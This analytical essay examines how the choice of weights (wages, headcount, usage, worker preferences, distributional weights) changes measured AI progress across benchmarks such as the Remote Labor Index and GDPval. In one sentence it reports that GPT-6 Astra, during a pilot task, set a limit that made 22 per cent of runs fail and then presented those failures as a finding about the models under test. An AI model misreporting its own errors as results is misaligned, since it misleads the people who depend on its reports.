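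Some of the rise comes from more generous test conditions. The original tests had a budget of up to $30 per project, according to Scale AI. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed at least $50 per project, up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. It had also added a second agent that reviews each deliverable and sends it back for revision, which the Center says improves results. Rerunning the launch models under the new conditions would show how much of the gain comes from better models.

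Progress on GDPval is harder to track because several groups run their own versions. In OpenAI's original study, GPT-4o won 12.5 per cent of its comparisons with human experts and GPT-5 won 39.0 per cent. The best win-or-tie rate had reached 74 per cent by February 2026, but that figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 39 per cent because it includes ties. The highest score on Mercor's leaderboard, which uses the 220 public tasks from Patwardhan and colleagues, is 79.9 per cent. OpenAI now reports results for its newest models on an internal second version.

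Artificial Analysis uses Elo scores instead of win rates, and its scores from before and after a revision of the benchmark are not directly comparable. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Fable 5 a score of 1,932 on its version of GDPval. In September, it gave the newer Fable 5.1 a score of 1,853 on a revised version. That is 79 points below Fable 5's June score, even though Fable 5.1 was 130 points ahead of Fable 5 on the revised version, where Fable 5 must therefore have scored 1,723.

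Fable 5 has a score on both versions, so an analyst can use it to join the two scales. Adding the 130-point gain to Fable 5's old score puts Fable 5.1 at 2,062 on the old scale. Price statisticians use a similar method to join an old basket of goods to a new one. The method assumes that the gap between the two models would be the same on both versions, which is doubtful if the revision changed the tasks or the grading. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists version 2.1, so the series may need another link.

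Replacing tests also changes how fast a composite index rises. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which models had nearly reached the maximum score, and added two harder tests of office work. It had kept the index unchanged during several major releases for the sake of stability. A saturated test adds almost nothing to measured progress, so replacing it makes the index rise faster from then on, even if models improve at the same speed as before.

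For research skills, the broadest series is Epoch AI's general index. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Sets New AI Benchmark Over OpenAI* (Miller, 2026), a short news article, gives Fable 5 a score of 161 in June, against 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September. Epoch has re-estimated its scores since June, so the 5-point difference is approximate. On the Remote Labor Index, the same two models scored 15.8 and 20.8 per cent. That difference is also 5 percentage points, but the two scales are not comparable.

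### What a point means on each scale

The Remote Labor Index counts how many projects pass a fixed standard, so the effect of a given improvement depends on how many projects are close to that standard. Suppose the difficulty of projects follows a bell curve and a model improves by one standard deviation of that curve every year. Its pass rate would go from 2 per cent to 16, 50, 84 and 98 per cent. In the table, paid projects follow the same path as research tests but a year later.

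| Year | Research tests passed | Paid projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 84% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |

The underlying rate of improvement stays the same, but research tests seem to improve two and a half times as fast as paid work between the first and second years (34 points against 14). Between the third and fourth years, the ratio seems to reverse.

If the Remote Labor Index followed this curve, its best model would have improved by about 0.96 standard deviations in the nine months from October 2025 to July 2026, and by 0.78 in the four months after that. Measured this way, progress was faster in the second period, although some of it may still come from changes in testing.

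On GDPval, a win rate of 50 per cent means graders are split evenly, and a win rate of 100 per cent can't rise, however much better the model gets. A small improvement that every grader notices, such as tidier slides, can also raise the win rate more than a large improvement in the analysis.

Epoch's index has no such ceiling. It estimates a hidden ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and predicts scores from the gap between them:

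score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark respond to ability. The number of points between two models depends on the scale Epoch chose, much as a temperature difference depends on whether it is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### One pair of models on six tests

A fairer comparison uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Going from 50 to 67 per cent doubles the odds, as does going from 2 to roughly 4 per cent. The table uses odds to compare the scores that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The first three tests consist of work that people do for pay, and the other three are closer to research benchmarks.

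| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Rise in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 17.9% | 41.3% | 23.4 | 3.2 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.4% | 51.4% | 20.0 | 2.3 |
| AA-Briefcase (business projects) | 61.5% | 66.1% | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 52.6% | 74.6% | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 32.4% | 49.1% | 16.7 | 2.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 8.6 | 1.5 |

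With equal weights on the logarithms of the odds, the odds rise by a factor of 2.1 across the three tests of paid work and 2.0 across the three research tests. Shifting weight from one group to the other would barely change the measured pace. This follows from the covariance rule in the first section, because whether a test covers paid work is nearly unrelated here to how fast the skill improved. Shifting weight within the paid-work group, however, would change the pace a lot, because the slowest and fastest tests are both in that group (the table's first three rows).

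These are a developer's own figures for one pair of its models, so they can't establish whether research skills usually improve faster. The AA-Briefcase results also depend heavily on the scoring method. The table gives the share of marking criteria that a model meets, but Anthropic also reports an Elo score for the same test, which rose by 116 points. On the usual Elo scale, that multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by about 1.95. Fable 5.2 leads on the criteria, while Opus 5.5 leads on Elo.

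Odds aren't a common unit across benchmarks either, because the same gain in ability can change them by different amounts. In Epoch's formula, the log odds rise by α for each point of ability, and α differs between benchmarks. For example, if all the projects in a benchmark are about equally difficult, a small improvement in ability moves most of them from fail to pass. Comparing skills therefore requires knowing how much each one responds to the same input.

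### How paid work responds to compute

An analyst can convert the gain on each skill into effective compute before applying the weights. The analyst first estimates how much performance on a skill improves with each tenfold increase in training compute. Dividing a new model's improvement by that estimate gives the number of tenfold increases that would produce the same improvement.

The best evidence on how paid work responds to better models comes from *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform. A screening survey rejected about 90 per cent of applicants. Merali randomly gave each participant access to one of 13 language models or to none. Each then did a task from their own profession, such as revising a financial report or analysing the results of a trial, which took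 about 26 minutes on average. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if experienced professionals rated it at least 5 out of 7.

Access to any of the models raised basic earnings per minute by 81 per cent and the average grade from 3.3 to 3.9. Participants finished about 8 per cent faster for each year later that a model came out, which matters more for measuring progress. This result is only just statistically significant (p ≈ 0.04), and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 15 per cent.

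Merali then split the yearly gain into the effects of larger training runs and better algorithms. The natural logarithm of the time taken fell by 0.083 a year and by 0.061 for each tenfold increase in compute. Compute grew about sixfold a year in this sample, or 0.79 powers of ten, so it contributed 0.79 × 0.061 ≈ 0.048, or 58 per cent of the total. The remaining 0.035 comes from algorithms and anything else that changed, including users getting better at working with AI. Merali's abstract gives the split as 56 to 44, but the discussion gives 58 to 42, which matches this calculation.

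These figures imply a rate of algorithmic progress for professional work:

0.035 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 0.57 powers of ten a year

On an index weighted towards professional tasks, better methods alone multiply effective compute by about 3.7 per year, which is a doubling roughly every six months. Ho and colleagues, who measured progress entirely by next-word prediction, estimated a doubling every 8.4 months. The two measures therefore give roughly the same pace.

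But the agreement could easily be luck, because the response to compute is very uncertain (p ≈ 0.31). If the response were 0.030 instead of 0.061, the same calculation would give a gain in effective compute of about 95-fold per year, and if it were 0.090, about 1.4-fold. Both values are well within the margin of error, which includes the possibility that more compute doesn't speed people up at all. The estimate also seems to come from a regression that leaves out the release date. Larger models tend to be newer, so some of the gain that Merali credits to compute may come from better algorithms.

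The effect of compute on productivity also varies by type of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators and 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in compute made the translators 12.3 per cent faster, about twice the effect found for consultants, analysts and managers. A new method that cut both groups' time by 5 per cent would be worth 2.5 to 3 times as much compute for translators and about 7 times as much for the other professionals. The same time saving therefore counts as more progress in the field where compute helps less.

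### Applying the weights

An analyst can combine the converted gains in two ways. The first is to average the doublings across skills, as in the invented example from the first section. The second is to calculate how much extra compute, applied equally to every skill, would have saved the same amount of time. The second method gives more influence to skills that respond strongly to compute.

Suppose one doubling of effective compute cuts the time needed for coding by 6 per cent, for document work by 3 per cent and for dealing with people by 1 per cent (again invented). With wage weights of 10, 40 and 50 per cent and gains of 3, 1 and 0.5 doublings, the time saved is roughly

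0.10 × 3 × 6 + 0.40 × 1 × 3 + 0.50 × 0.5 × 1 = 3.25 per cent.

One doubling on every skill would have saved 0.10 × 6 + 0.40 × 3 + 0.50 × 1 = 2.3 per cent, so the year's progress was equivalent to 3.25 / 2.3 ≈ 1.4 doublings.

| Weights | Average of doublings | Time saved | Equivalent doublings on every skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research benchmarks | 2.4 | 13.4% | 2.7 |
| Usage | 1.7 | 8.0% | 2.1 |
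| Wages | 0.95 | 3.3% | 1.4 |

Research-benchmark weights give 2.5 times the pace of wage weights in the first column, 4.1 times in the second and 1.9 times in the third. A claim that research benchmarks overstate progress by some factor is therefore incomplete without the measure used. Time saved is closest to what an employer would notice. Equivalent doublings are more useful for comparing better methods with bigger training runs.

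Merali's results show the effect of weights. Each year of progress cut the time for analysis and writing tasks by 10.7 per cent, but the time for tasks that involved several steps in other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, fell by only 4.8 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With four-fifths of the weight on analysis and writing and one-fifth on multi-step tasks, the pace would be about 9.5 per cent a year. With the weights reversed, it would be about 6 per cent. The experiment probably understates progress on multi-step work, because participants used the models through a simple chat interface with little access to tools.

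The choice of what to measure can affect the measured pace of progress even more than the weights do. Merali had the same graders mark analysis and writing tasks done by models alone and by people using those models. A tenfold increase in compute raised the average grade of the models alone by 0.51 points, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People using the models scored about 4.35 whether their model was weak or strong, because they improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' work worse.

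### From time saved to the whole economy

Merali extends these results to the US economy with a version of Hulten's theorem. The calculation takes Acemoglu's 19.9 per cent of tasks and labour share of 57 per cent, and replaces his 27 per cent gain per task with 175 per cent. That figure is the 81 per cent gain from current models plus five more years of 8 per cent savings, as a midpoint for the decade. The result is

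0.199 × 0.57 × 1.751 ≈ 0.199,

or about 20 per cent over ten years, compared with Acemoglu's 0.66 per cent. Merali assumes that using AI is profitable for every exposed task, while Acemoglu assumes this for only 23 per cent of them.

The formula also treats a 175 per cent rise in output per hour as a 175 per cent cost saving. The two are nearly equal for small changes, but a worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the cost of each task by only about 64 per cent. The overall gain depends on how easily firms can shift towards the cheaper tasks, measured by the elasticity of substitution σ. With σ = 0, the same inputs give 7.8 per cent over the decade, and with σ = 1 they give 12.2 per cent. Merali's 20 per cent corresponds exactly to σ = 2, which means that firms would spend a larger share of their money on these tasks as they got cheaper. That is possible, but the paper gives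 no argument for it.

### Automation as a share of valuable tasks

Tom Davidson connects effective compute to economic value differently. In his 2023 report on the speed of AI takeoff, he measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automating the task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority.

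A task that makes up 2 per cent of the value of cognitive work adds 2 points to the measure once AI can readily do it, and nothing before that. Davidson's central guess was that raising the measure from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, or a little over 13 doublings. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, this would take four years.

Davidson's measure has some advantages over an average of capability gains. One skill that improves enormously can't dominate it, since a task counts for no more than its share of the value. It also doesn't need a price on small improvements in a skill. But it requires a judgment about every task in the economy, and the factor of 10,000 is a guess about a relationship nobody has observed beyond its early stages. The Remote Labor Index comes closest to a direct measurement, though it covers a small and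 unusual sample of tasks. Its 41.3 per cent figure also counts projects equally, whereas Davidson's measure would weight them by value.

Analysts could also use revenue to put a money value on capability scores. If a laboratory's revenue tripled every time its best model gained 10 points on a general index, an analyst could treat a 5-point gain as worth about a 1.7-fold increase in revenue. But revenue also rises when a company cuts prices, signs up more customers or launches a better app, and it can lag a new model by months. Revenue and an index could fit closely only because both were rising at the time. Revenue also combines every skill that customers pay for, so it can't show how much weight each skill should get.

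### A lasting difference or a lag

When research benchmarks rise faster than measures of paid work, the gap may be a lasting difference, in which AI improves more slowly at what paid work requires, such as judgment or using several programs together. Or it may be a lag, in which paid work follows the same path later, as in the invented table of pass rates. If it is a lag, the choice of weights affects how far along AI seems to be but has less effect on its measured pace over several years. If it is a lasting difference, the choice affects both, and the gap between differently weighted indices keeps growing.

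Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, suggest a reason for a lag. They tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected every submission or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

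An example shows how this could delay the economic effects. Suppose a task has ten criteria, a model meets each one independently with the same probability, and the work is usable only if it meets all ten. A model that meets 65 per cent of criteria completes about 1 per cent of tasks. At 90 per cent it completes 35 per cent, and at 98 per cent it completes 82 per cent. Going from 65 to 90 per cent therefore adds less completed work than going from 90 to 98. Real criteria aren't independent or equally difficult, so the pattern would be less extreme, but the completion rate would still rise slowly at first and then quickly.

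The Remote Labor Index has followed this pattern so far, which supports the lag. In *Import AI 464*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, expects it to continue. He thinks that AI systems are gaining economically useful skills faster than people are finding new work in which they have the advantage. The best score on the index was 16.1 per cent when he wrote that, and he asked what would happen to online employment at 80 per cent.

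Other evidence points to differences that may last. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index. Task length doesn't explain which freelance projects models can do, either. The Center for AI Safety found that current models still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a real-time game, but can finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours. If models need different skills for different projects, progress on the remaining projects may not follow the same curve as progress on those already completed.

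Both interpretations are hard to test while the benchmarks keep changing. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for comparing new models but hides progress on the work as a whole. If five remaining tasks averaged 65 per cent, including a sixth, automated task at 100 would raise the average to 71. Adding new tasks that models fail at also hides progress. An index of progress on paid work would have to keep its finished tasks at their original weights, as Davidson's measure does.

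SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, released a benchmark called GDPx in November. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET. They instead picked 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to have the most impact, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and left out government and real estate. If the rest of the economy is only lagging behind these fields, their progress is an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, but if the difference is lasting, GDPx will show a pace that most paid work never reaches.

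## Whose priorities the weights express

SemiAnalysis chose the fields for GDPx based on where it judged the strongest models would matter most. Other indices depend on similar judgments, even when their weights come from official statistics or usage logs, because choosing a source of weights also means choosing whose work counts and by how much.

### Pay against headcount

Under wage weights, saving an hour for a well-paid worker counts for more than saving an hour for a badly paid one. Comparing software developers with home health and personal care aides, who help older and disabled people live at home, shows the size of the effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 4.3 million aide jobs in May 2025, the most of any US occupation, and 1,687,890 software developers. The table takes aides' mean pay from Wagedex.

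| | Home care aides | Software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 4.3 million | 1.69 million |
| Mean annual pay | $36,120 | $148,100 |
| Wage bill | $155 billion | $250 billion |
| Share of the two occupations' jobs | 72% | 28% |
| Share of their combined wage bill | 38% | 62% |

Suppose AI gains 3 doublings of effective compute on software and 0.5 on home care in one year, the invented figures that the first section used for coding and dealing with people. An index of these two occupations rises by 2.0 doublings with wage-bill weights and by 1.2 with headcount weights, because wage-bill weights count one developer as much as 4.1 aides.

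Eight of the ten largest US occupations also lose influence when an analyst switches from headcount to pay, because they pay less than the average of $69,770. Among the eight, fast food and counter workers earn the least, at $32,150, and customer service representatives the most, at $46,590. The other two, registered nurses and general managers, gain influence.

Even the 38 per cent is probably too high as a share of actual pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts part-time and full-time jobs alike, and its annual pay figures generally assume 2,080 hours of work. If aides worked 30 hours a week on average, their wage bill would be about $116 billion and their share 32 per cent. However, the survey leaves out workers employed directly by private households, including some carers.

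Pay for the same work also varies by place. Registered nurses earn $150,280 on average in California and about $77,000 in Alabama, so an hour of nursing counts almost twice as much in California as in Alabama. Some of that gap reflects the cost of living. Differences between countries are much larger, and an index built on US pay gives no weight to work done anywhere else.

A wage weight can also change when the work doesn't. According to Wagedex, aides' median pay rose by 41.6 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while the median occupation's rose by 24.5 per cent. Each aide's weight therefore rose by about 14 per cent relative to the typical occupation. Labour shortages or higher minimum wages might explain the increase, and it is unlikely that clients needed 14 per cent more help.

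Weighting by headcount gives a ten-hour job as much weight as a fifty-hour one, and splitting one post into two doubles its weight. Hours worked would be a better measure if the aim is to treat everyone's time equally.

### Present customers

Usage weights favour people who already have an AI assistant and use it a lot. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the US accounted for 21.6 per cent of a sample of 1 million Claude.ai conversations, India for 7.2 per cent and Brazil for 3.7 per cent. The report also divided each country's share of usage by its share of people aged 15 to 64, so a ratio of 1 means a country uses Claude as much as its population would predict.

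| Country | Usage relative to working-age population |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.57 |
| United States | 3.62 |
| Germany | 1.84 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 |

In an index weighted by these conversations, a working-age American has about 13 times the influence of a working-age Indian. A country with 1 per cent higher GDP per working-age person has about 0.7 per cent more use per person, so a country twice as rich would have about 1.6 times as much.

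Appel and colleagues list several likely causes, including internet access, the share of office jobs, regulation and trust in AI. Usage data can't show whether Nigerians use Claude little because it can't help with most of their work or because their connections are slow. In the first case, a low weight fairly describes how useful Claude is to them. In the second, it reflects a barrier unrelated to how useful Claude would be.

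Giving poorer countries more influence might shift the weights in an unexpected direction, towards coding. The ratios imply that India has about 27 per cent of the working-age population in the countries covered, and the US about 6 per cent. Coding makes up more than half of Indian usage, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Raising India's weight from 7 to 27 per cent would therefore raise coding's share from about 33 to about 37 per cent, if the mix elsewhere stayed the same.

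This calculation scales up the usage of Indians who already use Claude, many of whom probably work in the country's large IT industry. The people missing from the data would probably use it for different tasks. Appel and colleagues suggest that usage becomes more diverse as adoption grows, but the evidence is weak. In their cross-country comparison, adoption explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in computing's share of use, and the relationship is not statistically significant.

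Weights based on local use would favor different skills in different countries. Legal help's share of requests is five times as large in Brazil as worldwide, and translation's is 6.4 times as large. A Brazilian index would therefore give progress in legal work much more weight than a global one would.

Customers are also a skewed sample within countries. In the user survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026 and reported in June, women made up only 12 per cent of the respondents whose answers it linked to their usage. Women's share of all users may differ, because the sample excludes people with fewer than five sessions. Claude Code's share of sessions was 6.3 points lower for women than for men in similar occupations. If women were half the sample and this gap stayed the same, Claude Code's average share of sessions would fall by about 2.4 points. This is a small change, but it leaves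 out the effect of women and men having different jobs.

### Commissioners and researchers

Task-value benchmarks reflect the priorities of whoever pays for them. OpenAI commissioned GDPval, and the data vendors Scale AI and Mercor helped create the Remote Labor Index and APEX, respectively. These companies have commercial reasons to care about work that businesses buy and that a model can deliver as a file. A trade union or a patients' charity with the same budget would presumably have chosen other tasks.

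The commissioner also chooses who judges the work, and neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index uses ratings from the people who receive it. For example, other property managers could rate a letter to a tenant highly even if it leaves the tenant unsure whether the rent is going up.

Research benchmarks mostly reflect what researchers find interesting and can score easily. The tasks that Wang and colleagues collected from 43 agent benchmarks cover 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families (56.5 per cent), and only two of the benchmarks are primarily about social interaction. Wang and colleagues point to neglect of both highly paid work, in management, and low-paid work, in personal care. Researchers' choices therefore don't simply follow pay, and replacing their weights with wage weights would increase the weight of management much more than that of personal care.

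### What workers want from AI

Another approach is to ask the people who do the work. Between January and May 2025, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed US workers recruited through Prolific, Upwork and LinkedIn about O\*NET tasks that people do on a computer at least once a month. After dropping occupations with fewer than ten respondents, they had 1,500 workers rating 844 tasks in 104 occupations.

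Each participant discussed their work and views on AI in a short recorded interview. They then rated how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them completely, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely), after considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job. Separately, 52 AI experts rated how well current systems could do the same tasks.

The average rating was above 3 for 46.1 per cent of tasks. Attitudes differed a lot by field, and in arts, design and media the share was only 17.1 per cent. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. Workers' wishes were only weakly related to what experts thought AI could do, with a rank correlation of 0.17, so weights based on wishes would differ considerably from weights based on exposure.

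Turning the ratings into weights also requires an assumption about how weak and strong preferences compare. If an analyst multiplied each task's average rating by the number of people who do it, a task with a rating of 2 and 200,000 workers would count as much as one with a rating of 4 and 100,000 workers. But "a lot" (4) isn't obviously twice as strong a preference as "slightly" (2), and the survey provides no way to determine how many weak preferences equal one strong one.

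Shao and colleagues argue that AI development does not match these wishes. One of their two main pieces of evidence is that the ten occupations with the strongest desire for automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of Claude.ai usage in an early sample. If usage were spread equally across the 1,016 occupations listed in O\*NET, any ten would account for about 1 per cent. Without knowing how many people work in those ten occupations, it is impossible to tell whether 1.26 per cent is too little.

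The other comes from start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator. A language model matched each company's description to tasks in the survey, and 41.0 per cent of the matches were to tasks that workers didn't much want to automate. Shao and colleagues report that the number of companies per task didn't differ significantly between wanted and unwanted tasks. If their dividing line is the middle of the scale, about 54 per cent of tasks are on the unwanted side, so 41 per cent is lower than random matching would give. The companies cluster in software and business analysis, but that is better evidence of a narrow focus than of a conflict with workers' wishes.

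Workers' preferences also bear on what an index should measure. For 47.5 per cent of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary, and the most common preference was an equal partnership with AI. Anthropic found something similar when it surveyed users on what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped to work with AI on something meaningful, and just over half hoped it would take over the tedious parts of their jobs. A benchmark that counts only fully automated projects measures progress towards the second hope but gives little information about the first.

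There are good reasons not to let workers set the weights alone. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may misjudge what AI can do and that others may hide their real views because they fear for their jobs. Clients' interests may also differ from workers'. A radiologist might enjoy reading scans, while a patient might want the fastest accurate answer.

### Free services and unpaid work

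Wages and revenue miss the value of things people get free. Consumer surplus, the gap between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it, includes that value. In 2019, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis, with Felix Eggers, estimated it for online services by offering people a choice between keeping a service and giving it up for a stated payment. They varied the payment to find the amount at which half of the participants would give the service up. This was about $17,500 for a year without search engines and $8,400 for a year without email, although most people pay nothing for either. In 2025, Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the approach to generative AI and estimated a consumer surplus of $97 billion in the US for 2024.

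The omission can push wage weights in the wrong direction. In Anthropic's user survey, 27 per cent of respondents said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. If many people draft simple contracts with an assistant instead of paying a lawyer, lawyers' total pay may fall. Legal work would then get a lower wage weight the next year, even though more people are getting legal help.

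These estimates cover a whole service, so they don't directly give weights for skills. Getting those weights would require asking people what they would accept in exchange for losing AI for one kind of task. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, as reported in *Research acceleration*. The median respondent said they would give up 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. The answers are hypothetical and come from people who probably value coding agents more than anyone else does, but the same question would work for a teacher or a bookkeeper.

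Consumer surplus includes free services, but it still gives more weight to people with high incomes. They will usually demand more money to give up the same service because each dollar matters less to them.

To value unpaid work, statisticians estimate how many hours households spend on cooking, cleaning and care, and multiply those hours by a wage. The estimates come from time diaries, in which people record what they did during a day. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that counting household work this way would have raised 2010 GDP by about a quarter.

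The value assigned to unpaid care depends heavily on the choice of wage. If a software developer spends an hour looking after a parent, that hour is worth about $17 at an aide's pay, which is the cost of hiring someone else, or $71 at the developer's own pay, which is what the developer could have earned instead. Using the carer's own pay values the developer's hour at about four times the same care given by an aide to their own parent.

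Suppose families provide twice as many hours of home care as paid aides do (an invented figure), and an analyst prices those hours at an aide's wage. Home care's share in the two-occupation example rises from 38 to 65 per cent, and the index falls from 2.0 to 1.4 doublings. Time diaries also record how long activities take, which O\*NET does not. But their categories are broad. Caring for a relative could mean lifting them out of bed or filling in an insurance form, which are very different tasks for an AI system.

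### Counting a dollar by who receives it

Governments face the same problem when they compare the costs and benefits of a policy. One solution is to keep money as the unit but count a dollar for more when it goes to somebody poorer. A common formula for these distributional weights is

weight on a dollar = (average income ÷ recipient's income)^η

Here η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. If η is 0, every dollar counts equally, and if it is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. The UK Treasury's guidance has used 1.3. US guidance issued in 2023 used 1.4, but the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

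The table applies the formula to aides and developers, using the same gains as before.

| η | A dollar of aides' pay, relative to developers' | Home care's weight | Index (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 38% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 72% | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 7.2 | 82% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 91% | 0.7 |

Setting η = 1 gives the same result as weighting by headcount, because dividing an occupation's wage bill by its pay leaves its employment. Headcount weights are therefore equivalent to wage weights adjusted on the assumption that a dollar's value to a person is inversely proportional to their pay. At the values of η that governments have used, aides get even more weight than their headcount would give them.

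Applying the formula to wages is a shortcut, because the weight should depend on who gains from an improvement, and that may not be the worker. If AI cuts an aide's paperwork by an hour a week, the aide might get a shorter week, the agency might make more profit, or the client might get an extra hour of help. Wage data don't distinguish between these outcomes. Household income would also be a better guide than individual pay, since some low-paid workers live with high earners.

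### An index of the work of building AI

Some indexes deliberately exclude nearly everyone's work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers only the company's own AI research and development, so it gives nursing, law and every other occupation a weight of zero. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* explains that the public needs to know how far AI is already building its own successors. Including home care would make the index less useful for that purpose.

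Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working entirely alone). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at that level in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

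Even an index this narrow needs weights for its tasks, and the choice of weights could change the score. In OpenAI's figures, its agents succeeded on their own 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing code for running finished models. With equal weights, the average success rate is 46 per cent. It would be 59 per cent if monitoring were 60 per cent of the work and the other two tasks 20 per cent each, and 39 per cent if writing code were half the work, launching 30 per cent and monitoring 20 per cent.

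The choice of unit also affects how much weight safety research gets. Raj reports that safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic spent on AI research in one week in July. Weighting research by computing power would therefore make safety a very small part of the index. Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power, so weighting by staff hours would probably give it more influence.

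Outsiders have trouble checking figures like these. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Readers can recalculate a wage-weighted index from public tables, but they have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

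### The defence of money weights

A large part of the case for weighting by pay is that the wage data are public. The Bureau of Labor Statistics samples about 1.1 million workplaces and publishes the results for reasons unrelated to AI. No AI developer can change what nurses earn to make a model look better, and an analyst who dislikes the resulting index can't easily adjust the data. By contrast, a small change in η, or in how to read a five-point scale, can produce almost any answer.

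Money also gives a common unit. Two workers who give different tasks a rating of 4 may want automation to very different degrees, and there is no way to check. Spending on accounting and spending on nursing are at least both measured in dollars, and for small cost savings Hulten's theorem gives a reason to add them up. The economist Arnold Harberger argued in 1971 that analysts should count a dollar the same whoever receives it. On this view, governments can address inequality through taxes and benefits, so an index doesn't need to adjust for it.

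These are good arguments for publishing a wage-weighted index, but they don't make it neutral. Counting every dollar equally means setting η = 0, which is as much a judgment about whose gains matter as setting η = 1. Leaving inequality to the tax system also assumes that governments will redistribute the gains from AI, and no tax system moves money on that scale from the US to Nigeria.

Money weights are also easier to adjust than they look. The underlying data are hard to manipulate, but the analyst chooses whether to use mean or median pay, how to split an occupation's pay among its tasks, and which rule to use for exposure. The choice of exposure rule alone can triple the estimate. A single Bureau of Labor Statistics table lists both the number of jobs and their pay, so anyone who publishes a wage-weighted index could add a version weighted by headcount with almost no extra work and let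 readers see how much the result depends on the weights.

### Whether published weights steer developers

Weights would matter more if developers optimized for them. Wang and colleagues call benchmarks a primary driver of agent development, but they don't test this claim.

A simple model gives an idea of how strong the effect could be. Suppose a developer wants to raise an index as much as possible and divides a fixed amount of effort among skills. Each skill has diminishing returns, with a gain of bᵢ√eᵢ, where eᵢ is the share of effort spent on it and bᵢ is how easy it is to improve. At the best split, a little more effort adds the same amount to the index whichever skill it goes to, which requires √eᵢ to be proportional to wᵢbᵢ. So

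eᵢ = (wᵢbᵢ)² ÷ Σ (wⱼbⱼ)².

In this model, doubling one skill's weight relative to another's quadruples the relative effort it receives. If software and home care were equally easy to improve, software would get 72 per cent of the effort under wage-bill weights and 13 per cent under headcount weights. If software were three times as easy to improve, it would get 96 and 58 per cent. Weights therefore have a strong effect, but a large difference in ease can still keep most of the effort on software.

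Real developers also want revenue, which influences what they build whether or not anyone publishes an index. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. Fifteen days of that usage comes to about a year's pay for a home care aide. A company that sells AI has a strong incentive to build tools for people who use them at that rate. Wage weights would mostly reinforce this incentive. Headcount weights would work against it, so they would probably have less effect than the model implies.

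Some evidence is consistent with steering. Benchmark builders keep tasks private because they expect developers to train on public ones. Shao and colleagues matched research papers on AI agents to the tasks in their survey, and the three tasks with the most papers, over 1,100 each, were all in computing. But researchers may write both coding papers and coding benchmarks because they know how to program, in which case neither causes the other.

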